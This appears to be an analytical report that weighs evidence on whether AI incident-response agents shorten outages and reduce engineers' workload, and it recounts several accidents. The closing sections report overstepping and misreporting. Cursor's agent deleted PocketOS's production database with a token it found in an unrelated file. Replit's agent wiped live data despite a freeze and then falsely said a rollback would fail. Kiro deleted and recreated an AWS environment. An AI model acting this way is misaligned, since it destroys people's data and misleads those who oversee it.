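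The study then compared the change in resolution times at organisations that adopted Copilot with the change at those that did not, a method known as difference-in-differences. If times fell by 5% in both groups, Copilot would be counted as having no effect. Before adoption, incidents took an average of 58 minutes at the adopters and 53 at the others. In the third month, the others averaged 52. The same proportional change would have brought the adopters to about 57 minutes, but their average was roughly 40, which is 30.1% lower.

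This estimate is uncertain. Incidents took an estimated 3% longer to resolve in the first month after adoption and 13% less time in the second, and chance could explain both figures. The third month's reduction was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and given its standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The organisations may have needed three months to learn how to use the tool, as Bono and colleagues suggest. But testing three months separately also raises the chance that one of them shows an improvement by luck.

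The study measured the time from when an analyst opened an incident to when somebody marked it as resolved, so the figure leaves out any time the incident spent waiting for attention. The main analysis also excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours. This makes sense for a study of analysts' productivity, because shift changes and new priorities can prolong an incident for reasons unrelated to Copilot. But these long incidents have the most influence on a company's MTTR.

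Matching cannot remove every difference between buyers and non-buyers. A security team with a larger budget might buy Copilot and hire more analysts in the same month. The organisations that expected to gain most were probably the most likely to buy, in which case the tool would help other organisations less.

*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, includes a problem closer to a faulty configuration change. A company may apply two policies to the same laptop, one requiring a longer password than the other, and an administrator has to settle the conflict before the device gets the right setting. Copilot lists the devices and settings involved, and the administrator decides what to change. Across 207,804 conflicts at 494 organisations, adopters settled them 54.3% faster than the comparison with non-adopters would predict. The estimate stayed between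 38% and 56% when the researchers changed their assumptions, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the organisations chose for themselves whether to adopt Copilot, so the objection about budgets applies here too.

This study also counted how often analysts had to reopen a security incident, to check whether resolutions lasted. Its main estimate is a fall of 68.4% in the third month, but this excludes organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents, on the grounds that their data was abnormal. With those organisations included, the fall is 18.9% and could be due to chance. The evidence that Copilot made analysts faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced reopened incidents.

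When Copilot adopters used the web portal to classify alerts about possible leaks of confidential data, they took 18.4% less time on real leaks, but the study found no significant saving on false alarms.

### DrP's 20% at Meta

For more than five years, Meta has used a system called DrP to investigate incidents. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers write their investigation steps as programs called analysers. An alert can start the right analyser automatically, and the result appears on the alert page within a few minutes. One analyser can call another, so the checkout service's analyser could call the payment service's analyser to check whether payments are healthy. The system ran about 50,000 analyses a day for more than 300 teams.

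DrP differs from the operations agents that most companies now sell. Its analysers follow steps that engineers have coded, with help from statistics and machine learning, and Meta was still working on adding language models. DrP can open a task or propose a code change after an investigation, but it mainly advises. Meta at first hoped to automate investigations completely, but gave up because analysers went out of date, the statistical methods raised false alarms and missed real faults, and some engineers did not trust a fully automatic system.

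Somani and colleagues studied every incident at Meta over more than a year that had complete records and a formal review afterwards. A committee checked the times, so they are more reliable than most incident data. The average time from detection to resolution was 20% shorter for incidents in which engineers used DrP than for the others.

DrP was not randomly assigned to incidents. A team can only program an analyser for a kind of failure it understands well enough, and engineers would probably resolve such failures faster even without one. Restricting the comparison to reviewed incidents makes the two groups more similar in severity, but not in how familiar the failures were.

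Somani and colleagues also compared eight teams with themselves, before and after they adopted DrP. The last column here is calculated from their hours.

| Team | Analysers | MTTR before, hours | MTTR after, hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 771.6 | 139.2 | 82% |
| 2 | 92 | 613.8 | 154.2 | 75% |
| 3 | 66 | 621.9 | 97.1 | 84% |
| 4 | 48 | 488.0 | 154.0 | 68% |
| 5 | 39 | 329.0 | 139.0 | 58% |
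| 6 | 29 | 108.0 | 29.1 | 73% |
| 7 | 23 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 36% |
| 8 | 12 | 286.6 | 267.3 | 7% |

Somani and colleagues report that Team 7's MTTR fell by 56.1%, but a fall from 44.3 hours to 28.4 is only 36%. The error matters because they conclude that teams with at least ten analysers cut their MTTR by 50% to 80%. All eight teams in the table have more than ten, and two of them cut theirs by much less than 50%.

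Comparing a team with itself removes lasting differences between teams, such as how complex their systems are, but not changes within a team over time. A team is most likely to invest in better tools after a run of long incidents, and its average would usually fall afterwards even without them, because extreme periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Team 1 started with an average of 32 days per incident. Somani and colleagues don't report how many incidents each average covers, so one or two very long incidents could account for much of the improvement.

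The broad pattern is still plausible, since the teams that automated more of their investigations mostly improved more. But the teams that wrote dozens of analysers also thought a lot about how their systems fail, which may have helped them when DrP was not involved.

### What could produce Diviner's 52%

The best production record for a language-model agent comes from Meta's own study of Diviner, which investigates incidents but cannot change anything. Ghosh and colleagues report that the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%) for incidents in which Diviner took part. This figure is for groups of incidents where service owners had given Diviner diagnostic procedures for their own systems. Without such procedures, the reduction was between zero and 10%.

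The confidence interval is narrow because Meta has many incidents, but it only accounts for random variation. It would be just as narrow if Diviner had no effect but took part in easier incidents. To illustrate how large this bias can be, suppose that engineers mitigate a familiar kind of incident in 60 minutes and a new kind in 240, and that Diviner makes no difference to either.

| | Familiar incidents | New kinds of incident | Mean time to mitigate |
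|---|---|---|---|
| With Diviner | 80 | 20 | 96 minutes |
| Without Diviner | 25 | 75 | 195 minutes |

The incidents with Diviner end 51% sooner on average, even though it has not shortened a single one.

Diviner starts from alerts and works best with written procedures, so it may take part more often in incidents that would have ended quickly anyway. Incidents vary enough in length for this to matter. At Meta, the median time to mitigate varied more than tenfold between causes. At Microsoft, An and colleagues examined about 1,000 high-severity incidents and found that those with a troubleshooting guide took 60% less time to mitigate than those without, a larger gap than Diviner's. Yan, Chen and colleagues, who studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, suggest that monitors speed up mitigation partly because their alerts often link to a guide.

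Adopting Diviner could also affect the result, because a team has to write down how to diagnose its service before Diviner can use that knowledge. Engineers can use those instructions too, and while writing them the team may find and fix a missing alarm or a confusing graph. Some of the difference between 52% and the 0–10% elsewhere could therefore come from this preparation rather than the agent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in adoption, incident mix, staffing or monitoring may have contributed to their results.

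Some biases would make Diviner look worse than it is. It took a median of seven minutes to produce a first useful hypothesis and about 15 to finish. If an engineer fixed a problem in three minutes, nobody may have started Diviner, and that short incident would count as one without it. People may also use Diviner when they are stuck. Without more detail on how each investigation began, it's hard to tell which bias is larger.

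Diviner's accuracy provides a rough check on the 52% reduction in average time to mitigate. It named the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and at least pointed engineers in a useful direction in 60%. If it saved time only in that 60%, and all incidents were equally long, it would have to shorten each incident it helped with by 87% to lower the average by 52%. A reduction that large seems unlikely, because time to mitigate also includes coordinating people and waiting for the service to recover. Diviner may have been more accurate for the teams that had prepared it, but something else probably explains part of the 52%.

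Accuracy also depended on the type of failure.

| Cause of the incident | Exact cause found | Useful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% |
| Traffic and load | 42% | 65% |
| Code release or defect | 40% | 54% |
| Memory leak or exhausted resource | 30% | 45% |
| Experiment rollout | 25% | 36% |

Diviner did best where measurements show the chain of causes directly. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to missing data, such as a history of which users were in which experiment. The payment service's memory leak would belong to one of the types on which Diviner did worst.

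Diviner probably also saves some time. Meta now starts it from early alerts, before the problem is serious enough to call an engineer. In matched incidents, this made its findings available about half an hour sooner at the median. An engineer who already has a correct explanation when opening the incident has an advantage, but Ghosh and colleagues measured when the findings were ready, not whether anyone used them.

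They also ran a fairer test on past incidents, giving Anthropic's Claude the same starting information with and without Diviner's software. Diviner raised the score for naming the exact cause by 11 percentage points, to 30%, and cut the agent's average running time by 52%. This figure is unrelated to the earlier 52%, because it compares two versions of an agent working without engineers and measures how long the agent ran, not how long the incident lasted. Since both versions used the same model on the same incidents, the test shows that the procedures and checks built into Diviner improve its diagnoses.

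A company that connects an agent to its systems without writing procedures for it should probably expect something closer to the 0–10% result. Ghosh and colleagues add that an experienced engineer can be faster than the agent on familiar failures, and that a correct diagnosis has little value if it comes after the mitigation.

### A 17-week record with no baseline

Most companies have far fewer incidents than Meta. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed an AWS team of ordinary size that tried to measure the effect of an agent. The team had eight on-call engineers and ran an online service for data reports.

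The agent responded to every new ticket, so nobody chose which incidents it handled. It searched the team's runbook and the logs, then posted its analysis and recommended actions as a comment, typically within 36 seconds. In the second phase, it also read each ticket after the engineers closed it and suggested edits to the runbook. Engineers made all the repairs and decided which edits to accept.

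D'Antonio and Xie report that MTTR trended downwards and take this as evidence that the team resolved incidents faster. Their weekly tables do not support that conclusion. The totals for each phase are:

| Type of ticket | Phase | Tickets | Total days open | Mean days open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 (eight weeks) | 68 | 286 | 4.2 |
| Alarm | 2 (nine weeks) | 135 | 631 | 4.7 |
| Customer request | 1 | 9 | 70 | 7.8 |
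| Customer request | 2 | 20 | 191 | 9.6 |

Both averages rose from phase 1 to phase 2. The downward trend appears if one measures from the worst week, the third of phase 1, when alarm tickets stayed open for an average of 12.91 days, to the eighth week, when the average was 0.67.

The 11 alarm tickets from that third week account for half of all the days in phase 1. Without them, the mean for the phase would be 2.5 days instead of 4.2. In phase 2, the 26 alarm tickets from the seventh week account for more than a third of the total. A single fault can also open several tickets, so one bad fault may count many times.

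The rise in phase 2 may have come from a heavier workload rather than from the agent. The team received about 15 alarm tickets a week in that phase, up from 8.5, and busy engineers may leave minor tickets open for longer. The record has no period without the agent, so it can't show whether the agent had any effect, good or bad. D'Antonio and Xie say a study of this kind would have to run for much longer to determine the effect on MTTR.

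Even a useful agent would barely change these figures. If it had saved an hour of diagnosis on every alarm ticket, the mean in phase 1 would have been only about 1% higher without it, while weekly averages vary almost twentyfold. The tables also round each ticket down to whole days, so many one-hour savings would not appear at all. D'Antonio and Xie regret that the ticket system could not record the time to diagnosis, which an agent that only investigates is more likely to affect.

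The engineers liked the agent, and after the second phase they pressed to keep it. Their comments may be better evidence here than the MTTR figures, because the engineers could see whether a particular suggestion helped. They also saw the agent fail on an incident caused by a faulty internal library that no runbook mentioned. It offered a loosely related page about dependencies, and the engineer on call solved the problem without the agent and then wrote the missing runbook.

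### What vendors' percentages compare

AWS advertises that its agent can reduce MTTR by "up to 75%". That figure describes the best result, and most customers could see much less. At Meta, for example, one team achieved a reduction of 84% with DrP, while the average across the company was 20%.

Other vendors report averages but compare their product with something other than an engineer. Causely is software that gives AI agents information about which problems in a system cause which symptoms. *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study of the software, reports a test with one active fault. Agents with this information took 63% less time to diagnose the fault than the same agents without it, and the share of correct diagnoses rose from 75% to 100%.

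The test also included a healthy system, on which the agents without Causely's information used up to 7.2 times as much time and computation as on the broken one, because they found nothing in the raw data to indicate that they could stop looking. Some reported incidents that did not exist. This matters to anyone who lets alerts start an agent automatically, since many alerts are false alarms. But the 63% only measures how much one product speeds up other AI agents on one fault, so a company whose engineers now diagnose incidents by hand can't use it to predict its own savings.

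## Effects on engineers' workload

An agent can shorten outages without reducing engineers' workload. Resolution time runs from the start of an incident to its end, regardless of how many people are working on it or whether they are all waiting for a queue to clear. Workload is the total time those people spend, plus the interruptions. Somani and colleagues treat the two as separate goals at Meta and measure on-call toil by the hours engineers spend triaging incidents.

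An agent can reduce or add to almost every part of the work.

| Part of the work | How an agent can reduce it | How an agent can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pages at night | It repairs the fault while the engineer sleeps, which requires autonomous mode | It wakes the engineer to approve a repair that could have waited |
| Investigation | It collects the data before the engineer arrives | It sends the engineer after the wrong cause |
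| People drawn in | It identifies the right team early | It blames a service that belongs to another team |
| Checking | It links each claim to its evidence | Somebody has to read the result and test it |
| Upkeep | It drafts changes to runbooks | Its runbooks, tools and permissions need owners |
| Hard cases | It hands over its notes | Engineers meet these cases with less recent practice |

Suppose the online shop's team has 20 incidents a month and each takes one engineer 45 minutes, for a total of 15 hours. The team adds an agent in approval mode, which cuts the engineer's time on each incident to 20 minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes a month. But the agent also investigates 100 minor alerts that nobody used to look at, and reading the results, at three minutes each, adds five hours. Keeping the runbooks and permissions up to date takes another four hours. The team now spends 15 hours 40 minutes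 a month, slightly more than before, although its incidents end much sooner. It also gets as many pages at night as before, because a person still has to approve each repair.

### Measured effort at Meta

Companies publish figures on how long incidents take more often than on how much effort they require from engineers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that in an A/B test at Google, incidents took 10% less time to mitigate with Incident Hypothesis, the company's advice tool, than without it. They also say the tool reduces engineers' mental load, but they don't give a figure.

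Ghosh and colleagues report Meta's estimates that engineers put about 15% less effort into an incident before mitigation when Diviner took part (95% confidence interval 11.0% to 18.1%), and that the time to mitigation was about 52% shorter. If both figures are right, engineers' effort per minute before mitigation rose by about 77% (0.85 ÷ 0.48 = 1.77).

Waiting could explain much of the gap between the reduction in incident length and the reduction in engineers' work. An incident might last 100 minutes but need only 30 minutes of engineers' attention, with the rest spent waiting while the right colleague is found and the service recovers. With Diviner, the incident would last 48 minutes, which is 52 fewer for users, but it would still need 25.5 minutes of attention, saving engineers only 4.5 minutes. The same figures would arise if Diviner brought several people into the incident at once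 instead of one after another.

Like the 52%, the 15% may be overstated because Diviner may have taken part in easier incidents. It also covers only the work before mitigation. It leaves out the lasting fix, the written review and the upkeep of Diviner's procedures, so the net saving is probably smaller.

Somani and colleagues measured how DrP, Meta's system of coded investigations, changed the number of steps an engineer takes in three scenarios: errors in a service, failing containers in a shared pool, and faulty input data for a machine-learning model. Compared with the recommended manual procedure, DrP cut the number of steps by a factor of 4 in the simplest scenario and 20 in the most complex. In each scenario, the engineer's only remaining step was to read the result on the alert page.

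The number of steps is a poor measure of how long the work takes. Running a saved query and working out why two graphs differ each count as one step, but the first might take ten seconds and the second half an hour. An experienced engineer may also skip half of the written procedure. "Read the result" counts as one step even if the result is wrong and the engineer has to start again by hand. The comparison does show that DrP automates a lot of repetitive querying, which is toil by most definitions.

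Somani and colleagues also found that DrP shifted work from experts to less experienced engineers. The less experienced engineers could handle complex investigations without waiting for experts, who then had more time for other projects. This can be very valuable to a company even if total hours barely change.

### What Microsoft counts as an hour saved

Microsoft has published several totals for its own use of Azure SRE Agent. The first appeared in a company blog post, *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025).

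| Date | Incidents | Engineers' hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Not given | Over 20,000 |
| March 2026 | Over 35,000 | Over 20,000 |
| April 2026 | Over 35,000 in nine months | Over 50,000 in nine months |
| August 2026 | Over 1.5 million | Not given |

The March figure comes from the announcement that the product was on general sale. Microsoft gives 20,000 hours as a total in one version of the announcement and as a monthly figure in another. At 20,000 hours a month, the product would have saved 180,000 hours in nine months, more than three times what AbdulAziz reported in April. The total is therefore more believable, although it would mean that the figure had not changed since November.

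The March and April posts are also hard to reconcile. Both give 35,000 incidents, but the hours saved rose from 20,000 to 50,000, which raises the average saving per incident from 34 minutes to 86. Microsoft may have updated only one number, or begun to count other kinds of work. AbdulAziz quotes one engineer who was glad to be rid of quota requests, which the team had handled by hand.

None of the posts explains how Microsoft calculated the hours saved. The result depends heavily on an estimate of how long each incident would have taken without the agent, which nobody can observe. AbdulAziz reports that the team behind Azure App Service, which hosts web applications, now mitigates incidents in 3 minutes, compared with an average of 40.5 hours when only people worked on them. Engineers surely did not work for 40 hours on each incident, but if a company counted elapsed time as saved labour,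 fewer than 500 such incidents would add up to 20,000 hours.

A useful estimate of the time saved would take the time engineers actually spent on similar incidents and subtract the time they now spend setting up the agent, reading its output and correcting its mistakes. Even if the reported saving of 50,000 hours over nine months is accurate, it comes to only about 4.3 hours a month for each of the 1,300 agents that Microsoft said it was running in March.

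The August figures come from Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), which says that the agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" without a person. The incident total is over 40 times the April count, so Microsoft is probably including many minor alerts that it left out before. If the agent had resolved half of the 1.5 million incidents and saved 86 minutes on each, it would have saved more than a million hours, which Microsoft has not claimed.

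Microsoft says that performance alerts at Ecolab, a water treatment and hygiene company, fell from 30–40 a day to fewer than 10. On-call engineers would notice fewer interruptions, but the drop is an improvement only if the team fixed the causes or removed false alarms rather than merely silencing the alerts.

### The work of checking and upkeep

Reading an agent's conclusion takes a few minutes, and a wrong one can cost much more. Suppose reading takes three minutes, a useful lead saves 20 minutes and a misleading one wastes 15. Diviner pointed engineers in a useful direction in 60% of scored cases. If every other case misled them, the average gain would be:

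0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 15 − 3 = 3 minutes

For memory leaks, where Diviner was useful only 45% of the time, the same calculation gives a loss of about two minutes. The assumption is harsh, because Diviner can also report that it has not found the cause, which wastes little time. An agent that reports when it has not found the cause can therefore save more work than a slightly more accurate one that always gives an answer.

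Links to evidence make an agent's claims quicker to check, but an engineer still has to find out which claims the evidence doesn't support before changing production. Ghosh and colleagues score how well Diviner's claims and reasoning steps follow from the evidence it cites, and the average is 80%.

An agent's advice must also reach engineers in time to save them work. In *Autonomous Incident Response Works* (del Águila), a consultant describes teams whose agent posts its advice in a chat channel that nobody watches during an incident. The engineer reads it twenty minutes later, after finding the same cause by hand.

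Somani and colleagues say that an engineer can write a simple or medium-complexity DrP analyser within a day and a complex one in a few days, but that covering all of a team's investigations usually takes a few months. If an analyser takes eight hours to write and saves 20 minutes per use, it takes 24 uses to recover the time spent writing it. Analysers also need maintenance whenever the service changes, and Somani and colleagues advise teams to plan for this as they would for any other software. For very simple and repetitive investigations, they think an ordinary dashboard may be the better choice.

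Engineers still have to do this work when an agent uses a language model. Diviner's procedures go out of date as services and their owners change, and a central team cannot maintain them all, so each service's owners have to. Diviner drafts some of the updates. In more than 100 rounds of drafting, it has proposed about 30 new procedures, which the owners have to review. They accepted 90% of the proposals that had already passed Diviner's tests, so little of their reviewing was wasted.

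Google collects engineers' corrections during the incident. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests a description of what ended it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. Papapanagiotou and colleagues chose this method because labelling incidents separately is tedious. Reviewing the suggestion takes very little time per incident, but it is a new task for the engineer.

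### What surveys of toil can show

Catchpoint, which sells monitoring software, conducts the longest-running survey of toil. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), the median respondent reported spending 34% of working time on toil. A quarter reported 20% or less, and a quarter reported 50% or more.

Catchpoint has published conflicting figures for how much toil has risen. With the previous year's survey, it reported that the median had gone up from 25% to 30%, the first increase after five years of decline. But a Catchpoint blog post from February 2026, *SRE Report* (2026), compares the new figure of 34% with 20% the year before. The rise was therefore either 4 points or 14. The smaller rise seems more likely, because 20% is also the lower quartile in the new survey and somebody may have copied the wrong number. A 4-point change between two groups of a few hundred volunteers could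 easily come from who chose to answer.

Catchpoint also asked people at organisations that had adopted AI how it had affected toil. Overall, 49% said toil had fallen, 35% saw no change and 16% said it had risen. The answers varied greatly by respondents' rank.

| Role | Toil fell | No change | Toil rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual engineers | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Team leads | 39% | 32% | 29% |
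| Managers | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Directors | 60% | 29% | 10% |

Catchpoint suggests that managers and engineers may both be right, because managers notice clearer reports and shorter meetings while engineers deal with the new tools. But the people who do repetitive work can better judge how much of it there is, and fewer than two in five of them said it had fallen. The February post lists some of the tasks that have replaced it, including tuning prompts, reviewing suggestions and explaining the AI's actions to colleagues.

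The survey provides little evidence about agents that change production. Catchpoint collected its 418 responses in July and August 2025, before AWS previewed its agent, and only 18% of respondents said their organisation was already using AI agents. "AI" in the question could also mean a chatbot or a coding assistant. A survey of this kind cannot separate the effect of AI from that of staff cuts, growth or an ageing system. Catchpoint also has an interest in its conclusion that AI works best for teams with better monitoring, because it sells monitoring tools.

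Other surveys give more positive or more negative results, depending partly on who answered. In *State of Observability 2025 Reveals Why Business Growth Runs on Telemetry Data*, by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, 78% of respondents said AI lets them spend more time on innovation than maintenance. In a survey of 820 people by Perforce (2026), a maker of development tools, 87% predicted that AI would let engineers do less scripting and more system design. More than half of Perforce's respondents were top executives.

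Del Águila cites an April 2026 survey by NeuBird, which sells AI for incident response. The survey of 1,039 people in operations found that most engineering teams spend 40% of their time on incidents. This figure is not comparable with Catchpoint's 34% for toil, because much toil is unrelated to incidents and some incident work does not count as toil. NeuBird's survey also found that 44% of organisations had an outage in the past year linked to suppressed or ignored alerts, which is a reason to be careful about counting fewer alerts as a success.

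Among software developers more broadly, the share who told Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders in that survey reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. This seems to conflict with Catchpoint's finding that managers see the larger benefit, though a manager could easily experience both the benefit and the extra work.

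### Whether AI-written code creates more incidents than agents absorb

Operations agents are arriving at the same time as coding agents, so an engineer's total workload depends on both:

workload = number of changes × incidents per change × effort per incident

A 15% cut in effort per incident, as with Diviner, offsets an increase of about 18% in the number of incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's goal of quadrupling the number of changes. If each change is as risky as before, agents would have to cut effort per incident by 75% to keep the workload level. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that advice alone will not hold the cost of operations steady at that pace, and that agents will have to make repairs themselves.

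More changes can also make each incident harder to resolve. If dozens of changes have gone out since the last good version, a rollback may remove a security patch along with the fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore expect teams to rely more on switching off individual features and on AI-written fixes, both of which require an engineer or agent to know exactly which change caused the fault.

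The best-known evidence that AI adds to instability is DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people run by Google with several corporate sponsors. RedMonk, an analyst firm, quotes its finding that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability". People who used AI more also reported being more effective and spending more of their time on valuable work than similar colleagues did. Developers' working days can therefore improve even if on-call work gets worse.

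The finding is a correlation between people's answers. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute* points out that DORA did not show that AI-written code directly causes more failures, and that the number of changes may be part of the problem. Harvey of DORA told TechTarget that it was unsurprising for speed to improve before stability. DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI, summarised in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), similarly expects productivity to dip temporarily after adoption while people learn the tools, spend longer reviewing code, and expand testing and approval to handle the extra volume.

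CircleCI records automated build and test runs, so its data don't rely on self-reporting. Thoughtworks reports that average activity in these data rose 59% in a year, while the success rate on main branches, which hold the code teams intend to release, fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. CircleCI recommends 90% and estimates that a team making five changes a day loses an extra 250 hours a year to debugging and blocked releases.

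But those failures happen before release, and much of the new code was never released. For the median team, activity on the main branch fell by 7%, even as work on new features rose by 15%. AI-written code has created more work in the pipeline. It may well be creating more production incidents too, but neither DORA nor CircleCI counted those. A company can check whether its own incident workload is rising by multiplying incidents per month by engineers' hours per incident and tracking the result.

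### Hard cases and lost practice

Agents tend to take over the easy incidents first, so counting the incidents they resolve overstates how much work they save. Suppose a team has 15 routine incidents a month that take 20 minutes each and five hard ones that take three hours each. An agent that resolves all the routine ones removes 75% of the incidents but only five of the 20 hours of work. The engineers get far fewer pages, which is an improvement, but each page now brings three hours of difficult work, up from an average of one hour.

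Engineers also practise less when agents do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Skills fade without use, and people learn how a system behaves mainly by running it. They can also watch a screen well for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

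According to Bainbridge, the first people to supervise an automated system often do well because they learned the job by hand, but their successors will not have had that training. The most reliable systems may require the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise. Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular spells of manual control or, where that was impractical, time on a simulator.

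In Google's white paper, Papapanagiotou and colleagues take almost the opposite position, calling it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when the work has outgrown them. They want engineers to design limits on what agents may do, choose the verified examples used to test agents, and oversee agents' behaviour.

Some skills matter less when a well-tested tool can do the work. An engineer loses little, for example, by forgetting the exact command for moving traffic out of a data centre. And if the number of changes quadruples, engineers won't be able to handle every incident by hand, however much they practise.

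Engineers who move to designing safeguards still need practice in diagnosis, though for different purposes. At Google, people still handle the incidents that AI Operator can't resolve. Experts also have to verify the best test examples, which requires knowing what the right repair would have been. An engineer who has rarely diagnosed a failure will struggle to set sensible limits for an agent that does it every day.

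To maintain engineers' skills, a team can break a test system on purpose and have them repair it without the agent, much like practice on Bainbridge's simulator. The exercise would also show whether their skills were fading. Few teams seem ready for this. In Catchpoint's 2026 survey, 17% of respondents said that their organisation regularly ran failure experiments in production, and 34% said it never had. Only 6% had protected time for learning, and the most common amount of learning time was three to four hours a month. If agents do save engineers time, some of it could go to these exercises.

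## Damage from changes that no one approved

A single bad change can cancel out months of time saved by an agent. The agents in the best-documented accidents so far were coding tools, not products built to respond to incidents. The accidents still matter for operations because these tools had access to production and ran commands that an operations agent might also use in a repair.

### PocketOS's nine-second deletion

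PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, an AI code editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how the agent deleted the production database.

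The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its password or key did not work for the system it was trying to reach. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk where a database keeps its data.

To delete the volume, the agent needed access to Railway, the cloud company that hosts PocketOS. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew this.

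The agent sent a single command to delete a volume, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold production data, and within nine seconds PocketOS had lost its database and the attached backups.

PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. The company restored it, but when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system kept charging them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

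Railway did recover it. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once they were in touch.

### Where the PocketOS accounts conflict

The recovery took either 30 minutes or more than 30 hours, depending on when you start counting. Crane wrote that a public message reached Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and quoted a reply, but later in the same post wrote that Cooper had not responded publicly. The 30 minutes must therefore be counted from a later conversation. The rental companies had been missing their data since Friday afternoon, but they were not completely offline the whole time because PocketOS ran on old data for part of it.

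Some early reports are out of date, including Techzine's report that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. Leib dates the deletion to Saturday, but Crane's post and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page date it to Friday.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Crane says they were on the same volume as the data, and quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Railway's account, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the command made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. Either way, PocketOS could not see or use any recent copy until Railway stepped in.

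The third disagreement is about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says some tokens were limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. These narrower tokens restrict which systems a program can reach, but Abdelwahab does not say they restrict what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses in production, a narrower one might still have let the agent delete the production volume.

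The agent's reasons for the deletion are the least certain part of the account. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command. Railway, however, confirms that it received and executed the command.

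### Whether to blame the agent or its access

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own written safety rules, but the agent deleted the volume anyway. Railway let one command destroy production data and, in Crane's view, sold customers "backups" that would be lost along with the original. Crane was using one of the most capable models then on sale, so the deletion can't be explained by a weak model.

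A legal commentary on Mondaq blames weak safeguards rather than the AI: the token had too much power, the deletion needed no confirmation, the backups were stored beside the data, and the agent did not have to ask a person first. A careless contractor with the same access could have done the same damage. The commentary assigns some responsibility to whoever set up Cursor at PocketOS, which Crane's post mostly does not.

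The two readings are compatible. Better permissions or a delay before deletion would have prevented most of the harm, whatever the agent did. But the token in that file had caused no trouble until an agent with a different job searched for a credential and used it. A company can miss credentials that an agent is able to find if it considers only the access it meant to give.

### Replit and a freeze that existed only in words

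Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform writes and hosts software. The app's database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had instructions to stop making changes, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

Nothing in Replit's software enforced that freeze. The app also used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. When some of its queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live records. An empty result can mean that the data is missing, the query is wrong or the agent is looking in the wrong place, and none of these is a reason to delete anything.

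The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, according to Fortune (2025), but he recovered the data manually. SaaStr says the false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

The Stack was more sceptical of Lemkin's story. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes, and Lemkin had not published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack also thought "production" was too grand a word for a hastily built trial project. These are fair reasons to doubt how serious the loss was, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called it unacceptable. Replit now gives published apps a production database separate from the one used in development.

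### Kiro and the AWS outage of December 2025

The AWS case comes closer to incident response. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026) relies on four people familiar with the event. They said AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said that in this and one other recent outage, engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention.

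Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have to approve the change, but the engineers involved had not required that. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

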